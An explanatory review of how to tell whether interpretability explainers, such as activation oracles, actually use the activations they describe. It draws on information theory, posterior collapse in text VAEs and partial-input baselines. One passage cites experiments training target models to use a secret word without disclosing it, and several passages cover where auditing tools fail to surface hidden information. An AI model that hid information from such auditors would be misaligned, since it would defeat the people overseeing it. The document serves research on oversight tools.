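# Detecting explainer models that ignore the thing they are explaining

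## What it means for an explainer to ignore its input

An explainer is a model that takes part of a language model's internal state and describes it in words. Researchers build explainers because nobody can read that state directly, and because it may hold information that never reaches the model's output, such as a guess about who the user is. The explainer is usually a language model too, so it can write a plausible description without using the state it received, and readers can't tell this from the description alone. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) calls the model under study the target model and the model that describes it the explainer model.

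### Activations and how an explainer receives them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one, called the token's embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adjusts every list based on the tokens before it, so the list for the word "bank" differs after a sentence about a river and after one about a loan. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Researchers also call it a vector, the mathematical term for a list of numbers. It usually holds several thousand numbers, and a person can't learn anything by reading them directly.

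A language model turns every word of its prompt into a vector, so an explainer can receive an activation in place of a word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives its explainer a fixed prompt with one special token and replaces that token's embedding with the rescaled activation. The explainer then writes a text, and a second model, which makes the system an autoencoder, tries to rebuild the activation from that text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that contains a layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" It scales each activation to the length of the vector already at its placeholder, then adds it to that vector after the explainer's second layer. In both designs the rest of the prompt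 is ordinary text.

A fluent answer is no evidence that the explainer read the vector, because the prompt still contains a well-formed question or instruction without the activation, and language models respond to those. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that an activation oracle answered questions about censored topics with no activation in the prompt, and on some topics disclosed more than it did with the activation present. The tone of an answer doesn't help much either. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and report that the oracles frequently answer even when confidence is low.

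### Ignoring as zero information

Suppose we ask an explainer the same question many times, giving it a different activation each time. If its explanations vary no more than they would if we gave it the same activation every time, the explainer is ignoring its input.

Information theory turns this into a number. Let V be the vector, Q the question and E the explanation. The conditional mutual information I(E;V|Q) is the amount by which uncertainty about the explanation falls when a person who already knows the question also learns which vector went in:

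I(E;V|Q) = H(E|Q) − H(E|V,Q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. The difference is never negative, and it is zero exactly when, for each question, the explainer produces the same explanations with the same probabilities whatever the vector.

Holding the question Q fixed matters because explanations can otherwise correlate with vectors that the explainer ignores. If a tester asks about refunds mostly when the target model has read a complaint, and about cooking times mostly when it has read a recipe, an explainer that only echoes the question will produce complaint-like text for complaints and recipe-like text for recipes.

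The definition also concerns probabilities, so a single output can mislead in either direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample their explanations with some randomness, so the same activation yields different wording on each run, and getting different texts for two activations doesn't prove that the explainer used them. Identical outputs don't prove that it ignored them either. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested oracles built on the Qwen models, which often answered "No" regardless of the question. On a task about sycophancy, a model's tendency to bend its answer to the user's wishes, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance. The activation still affected the oracle, but too weakly to change the printed answer. When the oracle was given one sycophantic and one ordinary case, its probability of "Yes"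 relative to "No" was higher for the sycophantic one about 83% of the time.

An explainer can score zero without being at fault. If every text in a test is in English, the right answer to "What language is this?" never changes, so even a perfect explainer's answers carry no information about the vector. The test set has to contain vectors for which the right answers differ. When explanations run to a paragraph or more, researchers can't count how often each text occurs, so they estimate the information from the probabilities that models assign to texts.

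### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose two explainers answer the same yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 vectors, and the true answer is "yes" for 900 of them. The first explainer always answers "yes", and the second is right on 80% of the "yes" cases and 80% of the "no" cases.

| Explainer | 900 vectors with answer "yes" | 100 vectors with answer "no" | Accuracy | Information about the answer |
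|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 900 "yes" | 100 "yes" | 90% | 0 bits |
| Right on 80% of each class | 720 "yes", 180 "no" | 20 "yes", 80 "no" | 80% | about 0.105 bits |

The constant explainer is ten points more accurate, but its output never varies, so it carries no information about the true answer. The other explainer answers "yes" 740 times in 1,000, and a 74-to-26 split has an entropy of 0.827 bits. Once the true answer is known, the remaining uncertainty about the explainer's output is that of an 80-to-20 split, or 0.722 bits. The output therefore carries 0.105 bits of information about the true answer. A perfect explainer would carry 0.469 bits, the entropy of the 90-to-10 split in true answers, so this one provides a little over a fifth of the available information. Of its 260 "no" answers, 80 are correct, so a "no" from this explainer raises the chance that the true answer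 is "no" from 10% to about 31%.

These bits measure information about the answer, while the definition concerns information about the vector. The data-processing inequality, a standard result, connects the two. With the question fixed, the true answer can affect the explanation only through the vector, so an explainer that carries 0.105 bits about the answer carries at least that much about the vector. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses the same inequality to show that an explanation cannot contain more information about a fact than the activation it came from does. An explainer that carries no information about the answer may still use the vector, for example if its answers depend on the length of the source text.

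### Six failures

Explainers fail in several ways that produce similar-looking explanations but differ in how much the explainer ignores the vector. In most of the invented cases below, the target model has just read the source text "Fog stopped the Tuesday ferry, so Marta took the train."

An explainer can ignore its vector completely and produce the same text every time. For example, it might describe the ferry sentence, a recipe and a page of computer code all as "a passage of informative text". A fact-checker might well accept this description because it is vague enough to be true of all three. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of outputs that are identical to those for other inputs. This catches word-for-word repetition but would miss the same message in different wording.

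An explainer can take its answer from the wording of the question. Given "Is the passenger annoyed about the cancellation?", it outputs "Yes, the passenger is frustrated by the delay," and it outputs the same text when the vector comes from the recipe. This explainer too ignores the vector completely, but the failure is harder to notice because the output changes with every new question, which makes the tool appear responsive.

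**An answer from the explainer's own knowledge.** Suppose developers train a target model on false documents that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model reads "We met under the tower that Eiffel built", and an explainer, given the model's activation vector and asked which city the model associates with the scene, answers "Paris". The explainer identified the tower from the vector but supplied the city from its own training. It partly ignores the vector. Its answer would change if the activation came from a sentence about the Colosseum, but not if the target model had learned something different about the tower. If the question had named the tower, the explainer could have answered without the vector. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in experiments with invented people.

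**A right theme with invented details.** For the ferry sentence the explainer writes, "A strike delayed Elena's Thursday flight." Disrupted travel comes from the vector and everything else from habit. The information splits accordingly. If T is the theme and D the details, then

I(E;V|Q) = I(T;V|Q) + I(D;V|T,Q)

and in this example only the first term is above zero. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give a real case. The source text stated that the real name of the performer Jonn Hart was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly had the text giving someone's real name, and then offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

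Replacing the vector with one from an unrelated text would not expose this failure, because the explanation's theme would still change as it should. Lek and colleagues instead compare closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book is equally useful for both texts and scores zero on their measure. Even this comparison may not show why an explanation gets a detail wrong. Zhao and colleagues list several possible causes, including the explainer's language habits, too little training data, and a poor fit between the activation and the model that decodes it. The detail may also be missing from the activation.

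**A paraphrase of the source text.** Every detail of "Marta went by rail because fog had halted the ferry" depends on the vector, so this explainer does not ignore its input. But the explanation tells nothing new to anyone who has the source text. An explainer can also answer harder questions by recovering the text and reasoning from it as an outside reader would. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion and point out that it lets an explainer match an ideal one on many tests.

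An explainer can ignore what an activation contains about one concept and still use the rest. For example, it might correctly identify texts about ferries, trains and buses, but write "a type of aircraft" for every text about balloons. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, produced this failure experimentally. They trained target models to use a secret word without disclosing it, then trained oracles on those models' activations. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the unmodified model recovered the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret recovered it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. A simple classifier could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so the information had reached them but was missing from their output.

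Such a gap barely affects an average over many vectors. If one text in 1,000 concerns balloons, then knowing whether a text concerns balloons provides at most 0.011 bits of information on average. An explainer could omit all of that information and still have an excellent overall score, which is a problem if an auditor is looking for that concept.

### Dependence, truth and computation

A critic of an explainer may ask whether its output depends on its input vector, whether the output is true, or whether it describes what the target model computes. Evidence on one of these questions is often mistaken for evidence on another.

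An explainer's accuracy and its dependence on the input are separate properties. Always answering "yes" is 90% accurate but ignores the input. An explainer that reversed every correct answer would always be wrong, yet it would carry the full 0.469 bits, since a reader who knew of the reversal could recover every answer. Denamganaï draws a related distinction between truth and provenance, meaning whether a description was written from the right conversation. A description of the right conversation becomes false when someone alters one detail, and a description of another conversation may happen to fit. A test that matches explanations to their activations therefore measures dependence but does not establish truth.

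Still, the first thing to establish is that the explanation depends on the activation. If an explainer would have written the same sentence for a quite different activation, the sentence is not evidence about this one, even when it is correct.

Denamganaï distinguishes facts determined by the source text, facts determined by the activation, and facts about the whole computation, such as what the target model plans. Only facts about the text are easy to check, and the usual checks for confabulation are limited to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results on false claims cover the input text and not what they call model cognition. Lek and colleagues also judge claims against the source text, and say that this does not assess how well an explanation describes internal computation. A low rate of false claims about the text therefore gives some indirect reason to trust an explainer's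 claims about the model's plans.

Explainers are of interest mainly because they might reveal what Li and colleagues call privileged information, meaning facts that a person can get by inspecting the model's internal state but not by prompting it and reading its replies. "The model is about to recommend a refund, although the user asked for a new ticket" might qualify if the target model had not yet written anything of the kind, but "The text concerns a cancelled ferry" does not. Even a fact that an explainer correctly recovers from the activation may not affect what the target model does next. For example, the activation may preserve the word "Tuesday" even though no later layer uses it. To show that a fact matters to the computation, an experimenter has to change it in the activation and see whether the target model's behaviour changes too.

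## 2015 to 2020: text decoders that stopped using their latent code

Around 2015, researchers found that some text generators ignored their input vector. The generators were part of models that learned to compress a sentence into a vector and then reconstruct the sentence from it. The vector, called the latent code, was supposed to hold the sentence's topic and style. In many training runs it held nothing, yet the generator still wrote good English. This failure became known as posterior collapse. Research on it produced several diagnostics that also apply to explainers, and an argument about when a generator benefits from using its vector.

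### The variational autoencoder for text

In an autoencoder, an encoder network turns a sentence x into a code z, and a decoder network turns z back into x. If training rewards only accurate copying, codes that lie between those of real sentences may not decode into sensible sentences. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) decoded points on the line between the codes for a sentence about buying groceries and one about horses. One point produced "horses are to buy any groceries".

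A variational autoencoder, or VAE, fills these gaps by making the code random. For each sentence the encoder outputs a distribution q(z|x), usually a bell curve for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. Training also pulls these distributions towards a fixed one, the prior p(z), usually a bell curve centred on zero. The objective to maximize is

L(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

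E_q denotes an average over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first term measures reconstruction by the log-probability the decoder assigns to the original sentence. The second is the KL divergence, the average of log q(z|x) − log p(z), which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this sentence departs from the prior. It is never negative and is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. To tell sentences apart, the encoder has to give them different distributions, which can't all equal the prior, so putting any information in the code incurs a KL penalty for at least some sentences.

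Bowman and colleagues' decoder was an LSTM, a type of network then standard for text, which writes one word at a time:

p(x|z) = p(x₁|z) · p(x₂|x₁,z) · p(x₃|x₁,x₂,z) · …

During training, the decoder sees the true earlier words at each step, and it is a complete language model even without the latent code z. In *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) remark that because such language models are so good, one needs "a very good reason" to add a latent code.

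### What collapse looked like

In nearly all of Bowman and colleagues' first training runs, the KL term went to zero. The encoder output the prior for every sentence, and the decoder behaved like an ordinary language model. Two changes to training, KL warm-up and word dropout, prevented complete collapse, but the decoder still made little use of the code. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, a plain language model had a test negative log-likelihood of 100 (lower is better). The VAE scored 101, including 2 from the KL term. The code improved the score only when the decoder could not see the earlier words. The score was then 135 without a code and 125 with one, including 15 from the KL term.

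In *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models*, Pelsmaeker and Aziz (2019) fed random codes to a collapsed VAE and had the decoder pick the most probable word at each step. Every code produced the same sentence, about a company's expected net income. When they instead drew words at random according to their probabilities, the same decoder wrote varied and mostly grammatical sentences, but the variety came from the random draws rather than the code.

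### Why ignoring the code can be the best solution

Melis, György and Blunsom (2020), in *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse*, briefly explain why collapse does not lower the training objective. Suppose the decoder can give every sentence its correct probability by predicting each word from the earlier words alone, so that p(x|z) = p(x) for every code z. The reconstruction term is then log p(x) whatever the encoder does. The encoder affects only the KL term, which it can make zero by always outputting the prior. The objective then equals log p(x), and no other model can do better on average.

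This supposition is reasonable for text, because any distribution over sentences can be written as a product of next-word probabilities, so a large enough word-by-word decoder can represent it without a code. Many image decoders, by contrast, generated each pixel independently given the code, so only the code could make the pixels fit together. Melis and colleagues prove more generally that a model that ignores its code can match the data perfectly only if the data have the independence that the decoder assumes.

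This argument shows that ignoring the code is as good as any alternative. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argue that with a strong decoder, using the code is usually worse. The objective can also take the form

L(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

where p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution over the codes that could have produced x according to the decoder and the prior. If the decoder uses the code, the true posterior differs between sentences and may have a complicated shape. The encoder's bell curves match it only roughly, and the mismatch lowers the objective. If the decoder ignores the code, the true posterior is just the prior, which the encoder can match exactly.

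Chen and colleagues explain the penalty through bits-back coding, a compression scheme. A sender who wants to transmit a sentence first sends a code, which takes −log p(z) bits, and then the sentence given the code, which takes −log p(x|z) bits. Several codes would have served, so the sender lets the bits of a second message determine which one to draw from q(z|x). After decoding the sentence, the receiver runs the same encoder and recovers those −log q(z|x) bits. As *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains, this refund gives the scheme its name. The net cost is

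−log p(z) − log p(x|z) + log q(z|x)

and its average over codes is −L(x). Suppose a word-by-word model needs 100 bits for a typical sentence. With a code, the sender might spend 12 bits on the code and 90 on the sentence. A perfect encoder would allow a refund of 2 bits, for a total of 100 again. An imperfect one might allow only 1, for a total of 101, and the sender would do better to drop the code. Chen and colleagues conclude that whatever the decoder can model without the code, it will, and only the remainder goes into the code. They expect this even if training finds the best possible solution.

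The argument requires a decoder strong enough to match the data, which the networks of the time were not. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, trained the same model in two ways, and one version collapsed. On text from Yahoo, the collapsed version had a loss of 329.0 and the other 328.2. On Yelp reviews, the losses were 358.3 and 356.9. These differences are small, but they show that a better solution existed, so the training process also contributed to the collapse. Bowman and colleagues suggested that the decoder learns more easily from the earlier words than from a noisy code, and that once it ignores the code, almost no training signal reaches the encoder. Melis and colleagues add that ignoring the code removes the noise that random codes bring into training, which also encourages collapse.

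### Diagnostics and their blind spots

The usual check was the KL term averaged over the data, known as the rate R. McCarthy, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Variational Neural Machine Translation by Promoting Mutual Information*, derive a way to split it, which for a plain VAE reads

R = I_q(X;Z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first part is the mutual information between sentences and codes. The second part is the marginal term, where q(z) is the mixture of the encoder's code distributions over the whole dataset. Neither part can be negative, so the rate is an upper bound on the mutual information, and a rate of zero means that the code carries no information about the sentence.

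A high rate proves much less, because all of it can come from the marginal term. Suppose the code is a single number and the encoder outputs a bell curve centred on 3 with variance 1 for every sentence. The rate is 3²/2 = 4.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the codes carry no information about the sentences. He and colleagues saw something similar on Yelp, where the rate rose early in one training run while the mutual information stayed small, and the model later collapsed. On Yahoo, a model with a reduced KL penalty finished with a rate of 19.1 and an estimated mutual information of 3.3. Testers should therefore report the mutual information and the marginal term separately, although the mutual information is harder to compute than the rate and He and colleagues' estimate of it is biased.

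Another common diagnostic counts active units, the coordinates of the code that respond to the input. For coordinate u, researchers compute

A_u = Var_x(E_q[z_u])

To count active units, researchers take the mean of the encoder's distribution for each sentence and count a coordinate as active if its mean varies between sentences with a variance above 0.01. The count measures how widely the encoder spreads information across coordinates, but not how much information it encodes. One of He and colleagues' Yelp settings had 3.8 active units on average and a mutual information of 0.1 nats. When Pelsmaeker and Aziz replaced the usual prior with a mixture of Gaussians, the count rose from 13 to 32 while the rate stayed at 5.

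Both the rate and the active units describe the encoder, and a decoder may ignore information that the encoder provides. He and colleagues separate the two cases:

- Inference collapse: q(z|x) = p(z) for all x. The encoder outputs the same distribution for every sentence.
- Model collapse: p(z|x) = p(z) for all x. By Bayes' rule, p(z|x) = p(z)·p(x|z)/p(x), so this happens exactly when p(x|z) = p(x), meaning that the decoder gives a sentence the same probability under every code.

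To see which came first, He and colleagues trained a VAE with a one-number code on artificial sentences and followed 500 of them through training. Early on, the decoder began to depend on the code for some sentences, while the encoder still treated all sentences alike. The decoder then gradually stopped depending on the code. When they updated the encoder many times for each decoder update, the model no longer collapsed. A tester who looked only at the encoder midway through the first run would have wrongly concluded that the decoder ignored the code. Kuzina and Tomczak (2023), in *Discouraging Posterior Collapse in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders Using Context*, make the same point about finished models, noting that an encoder can collapse because its family of distributions was poorly chosen, even if the decoder has not collapsed.

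A direct test of the decoder compares the probability of a sentence under its own code and under another sentence's code. Livne, Swersky and Fleet (2020), in *SentenceMIM*, plotted histograms of log p(x_i|z_j) for matching pairs (i = j) and mismatched pairs (i ≠ j). If the decoder ignores the code, the two histograms coincide. They also compared reconstruction costs on the Penn Treebank under the right code and under a random one:

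| Model with a 16-number code | Cost with the right code | Cost with a random code |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 105.2 | 105.9 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 91.9 | 163.9 |
| SentenceMIM, trained for high mutual information | 90.1 | 161.0 |

Replacing the code barely changed the VAE's results. The large gaps in the other two rows are harder to interpret, because a random code may be unlike any code the decoder was trained on, and an unfamiliar input can worsen the predictions by itself. The histograms avoid this problem because they use codes from real sentences. Pelsmaeker and Aziz measure the decoder's dependence on the code as the difference in next-word accuracy between the right code and a random one. Their untreated VAE had a gap of zero, and the models that used their codes had gaps of about 5 to 7 percentage points.

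An overall gap still doesn't show what the decoder takes from the code. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, therefore computed the reconstruction cost separately at each word position i and compared it with the cost c_LM(i) of a language model without a code:

improvement(i) = max(c_LM(i) − c(i), 0) / c_LM(i)

On all four of Bosc and Vincent's datasets, the improvement was concentrated in the first few words and near the end of the sentence. The code mostly recorded how the sentence began and how long it was. These models would have passed a check for a nonzero rate, yet their codes held little information about topic and sentiment, which the designers wanted them to capture. A lower loss at one position doesn't prove that the code stores that particular word, but Bosc and Vincent argue that the inference roughly holds, because the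 decoder works from left to right and distant words are only weakly related.

### Remedies

Bowman and colleagues' KL warm-up starts training with no KL penalty and raises it gradually to full strength. Their word dropout replaces some of the preceding words in the decoder's input with a blank token, so the decoder has to get the missing information from the code. Other researchers used permanently weaker decoders, set a minimum rate, or, like McCarthy and colleagues, added a mutual information term to the objective.

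Warm-up was unreliable. In experiments by He and colleagues, the standard warm-up schedule led to collapse on both Yahoo and Yelp, although much slower schedules avoided it. In Pelsmaeker and Aziz's comparison on the Penn Treebank, a gradual form of word dropout left the rate at zero, warm-up raised it to 3.3, and the methods with a target rate raised it to between 5.0 and 6.4. The target-rate methods also predicted text slightly better than the collapsed model. A minimum rate forces some information into the code, but Bosc and Vincent's models, which had a minimum rate, still used the code to store first words and sentence lengths.

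### What carries over to explainers

An explainer corresponds to the decoder alone. The target model has already computed the activation and the explainer's training doesn't alter it, so there is no encoder to collapse and no charge for the information in the vector. (Natural language autoencoders do have a KL penalty in training, but it applies to the explanation's text.) What remains is model collapse, which for an explainer is the same thing as ignoring the input:

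p(e|v,q) = p(e|q)

Here e is the explanation, v the vector and q now stands for the question.

The argument for ignoring the code only partly applies to explainers. Suppose developers train an explainer to reproduce reference explanations, which are texts they treat as correct. Without using the vector, the explainer can lower its average loss only to H(E|Q), the uncertainty about the reference once the question is known. Using the vector can lower this minimum to H(E|V,Q), a reduction of I(E;V|Q), the mutual information between references and vectors given the question. Using the vector is therefore the better solution whenever the references depend on it. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) contains a similar result for a VAE in which a separate part of the objective makes it worthwhile to store information in the code, whether or not the decoder uses it. In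 theory, the decoder then always gains from using the code, however powerful it is.

The gain can be small, however, and developers can remove it by accident. If someone could write all the references from the question alone, then I(E;V|Q) is zero, and an explainer that ignores the vector is already optimal. Even with good references, training usually shows the explainer the correct earlier words at each step. The chain rule splits the gain accordingly:

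I(E;V|Q) = Σ_t I(E_t;V|Q,E_<t)

where E_t is the word at position t and E_<t stands for the words before it. In the reference "The text describes a ferry that stayed in port because of fog", the explainer needs the vector to predict "ferry". After that, "port" is easy to guess from the words already there, and "fog" is one of a few likely causes. Most of the training signal therefore rewards good continuation. In use, the explainer has to continue from its own words, so if it writes "flight" instead of "ferry", the same habit will produce an airport and a plausible reason for a delay. Hiding some of the reference words during training would be the counterpart of word dropout.

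McCarthy and colleagues' translation models resemble an explainer more closely than a plain VAE does, because their decoder receives a source sentence along with the code, much as an explainer receives a question along with the vector. Their baseline collapsed despite warm-up, with a mutual information of 0.001 between code and source sentence and 0.000004 between code and translation. Their improved model reached 0.18 and 0.31, yet its loss per token was 3.16, compared with 3.17 for the baseline. Anyone watching only the training loss could easily have missed the difference, and the same may be true when training an explainer.

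### Estimating dependence from a few vectors

Livne and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong codes leads to an estimate of the mutual information between an explainer's outputs and its vectors. By definition,

I(E;V|Q) = average of [log p(e|v,q) − log p(e|q)]

over vectors v and explanations e that the explainer writes for them. The first term is easy to get by adding up the log-probabilities of the words in e with v as the input. The second requires the probability of e without knowledge of the vector, which is the average of p(e|v′,q) over all the vectors v′ that might have come up. A tester can approximate it with K vectors v₁ to v_K, one of which is the right one:

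estimate = log p(e|v,q) − log[(1/K) Σ_k p(e|v_k,q)]

The sum includes p(e|v,q), so the average is at least p(e|v,q)/K and the estimate cannot exceed log K. In base 2, log K is the number of bits needed to identify one of K vectors. On average, the estimate measures how much information the explanation gives about which of the K vectors the explainer received. If the tester draws the vectors at random, the average estimate cannot exceed the true mutual information, because the explanation identifies the right vector only through the information it contains about that vector.

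Suppose K = 4, so that the ceiling is 2 bits:

| Explainer | Probability of e with the right vector | With each of the three others | Average of the four | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the vector | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | log₂(0.1/0.1) = 0 bits |
| Uses the vector | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.13 | log₂(0.4/0.13) ≈ 1.62 bits |

A real explanation of several sentences has a tiny probability under any vector, but only the ratios between these probabilities matter. A single explanation can get a negative score if it is more probable under the other vectors, so testers need to average over many explanations.

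Against three unrelated texts, an explanation that gets only the general theme right may already score close to the 2-bit maximum, which leaves correct details almost no room to raise the score. To measure 10 bits, a tester needs at least 1,024 vectors. The tester can instead use closely related texts, as Lek and colleagues do, but the result then applies only to that selection and not to vectors in general.

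A ceiling of this kind may explain a plateau in He and colleagues' results on images of handwritten characters. As they weakened the KL penalty, the rate rose from 10 to 70 nats, but the estimated mutual information stayed between 3.8 and 3.9. They don't explain why. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91, so an estimate computed over groups of about 50 images would level off near that value however much information the codes held.

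The estimate also doesn't show which words depend on the vector. An explainer could score well against texts of different lengths by taking only the length of the source text from the activation and inventing everything else. A tester can again use Bosc and Vincent's method, computing the log-ratio word by word to check whether it is high at the words that make the claim, such as "ferry" and "fog", or only at the opening phrase.

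## 2017 to 2023: baselines that hide part of the input

Text decoders could ignore their latent code because the earlier words of a sentence already largely predicted the next word. Researchers found a similar weakness in benchmarks meant to require combining two inputs, such as a question and an image. One input was often enough to predict the answer, and they measured this by training models on that input alone. These partial-input baselines are easy to run and exposed flaws in many well-known datasets, but their scores are weaker evidence about models that receive both inputs than they seem.

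### Visual questions without the image

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it and outputs a short answer. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, examined VQA, a widely used dataset for this task. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions starting with "What sport is", and always answering "yes" scored 87% on questions starting with "Do you see a". The question writers could see the photographs, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one.

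A model that received only the question scored 48.2%, compared with 27.4% for always giving the most common answer and 60.4% for the best of three models that also received the image. Goyal and colleagues then asked workers to find, among 24 similar photographs, one that gave the same question a different answer. A question-only model has to give both photographs the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. The workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, such as one about a banana that isn't yellow. On the new dataset, the question-only model fell to 41.4% and the best model that also received the image fell to 54.2%.

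Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, compared full models' answers to the same question across many images. They used 263 questions that each came with at least 25 images. A simple model gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56% of these questions, and the winner of that year's VQA competition did so on 40%. Some of the repeated answers were correct, because people asked "What covers the ground?" only when the answer was snow. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) addressed this by rearranging the data so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and testing.

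### Hypotheses without their premises

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI used a similar method with more varied texts.

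Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier using only the counts of words and two-word sequences in the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with 35.4% and 35.2%.

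In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets:

| Dataset | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | 61.1% | 57.5% |
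| ADD-1 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| DPR | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On six datasets, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. On SPR, it also did better than the best published system, which could read the premise and scored 80.6%.

The clues in the hypotheses, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts, came mostly from the workers' habits. An easy way to contradict a caption about an activity is to write that nobody is there or that the person is asleep. Poliak and colleagues found "Nobody" in 52 SNLI hypotheses, all of them contradictions. For entailment, workers chose more general words, such as "animal" for "dog". For neutral hypotheses, they often added a purpose, which made the sentences longer. Half of all hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. They paired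 the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" and a neutral one about puppies running to catch a stick.

Datasets that didn't rely on workers to write hypotheses had other clues. For FN+, a program replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and the bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences. Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that their network correctly labelled "not entailed" and found only 20% grammatical, compared with 88% of those it correctly labelled "entailed". In SPR, general knowledge was often enough to choose the label. For example, "Experts were sentient" is true whatever the premise. An explainer that answers from its own knowledge can also get this kind of question right.

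### What a partial-input score shows

Suppose 90 of 100 photographs of traffic lights show a red light, and the question is always "Is the light red?" A baseline that isn't given the photographs answers "yes" every time and scores 90%. Another model checks the colour in each photograph and scores 100%. The baseline's score shows that a model can get most of this test right without the photographs, but it doesn't show how the other model found its answers.

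Let h be the hidden part of the input, s the visible part and y the right answer. A strong baseline shows that some rule f(s) often gives y. It doesn't show that a full model M(h,s) ignores h, which would mean that changing h never changes its output. The same limitation applies to the text-only baselines that researchers later ran for activation explainers.

A comparison of scores can sometimes prove that a model uses the hidden part of the input. A model that ignored that part could not score higher than the best possible model given only the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI and got 91% with the premise and 70% without it. A better hypothesis-only model may exist, but it would have to score 21 points higher to match the full model.

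Gururangan and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from their results, that models given both sentences rely heavily on artifacts. They called a test example easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it didn't. Their best full model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap is consistent with their conclusion, but the easy examples may also be easier for a model that uses both sentences.

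Similar scores with and without part of the input don't prove that a model ignores that part. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset of deliberately difficult examples, collected in three rounds. On the second round, a RoBERTa model trained on this dataset scored 43.3%, and a version given only the hypothesis scored 42.6%. On MultiNLI, the full model scored about 86% and the hypothesis-only version scored 52% to 55%. The full model had therefore learned to use premises, although they gave it almost no advantage on the second round.

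### Patterns that only the whole input contains

A low baseline score can mislead as well. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI with a code word in every premise (A, C or E) and another in every hypothesis (B, D or F). The two code words together determine the label:

| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
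|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

In the most extreme version, the dataset consists only of these nine combinations. Each code word then occurs once with each label, so a model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis can't exceed one-third accuracy. Each code word alone carries 0 bits about the label, and the pair carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A model that sees both can score 100% by memorizing the table, without understanding either sentence.

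Feng and colleagues also found such patterns in the real SNLI. The language model BERT scored 88.3% with both sentences, 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% with the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. That one noun was enough to solve 15% of the "hard" examples, the 29.9% that the model got wrong with the hypothesis alone. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". A person can't infer a contradiction from this, but children in front of cameras usually smile in photo captions, and similar training examples were contradictions.

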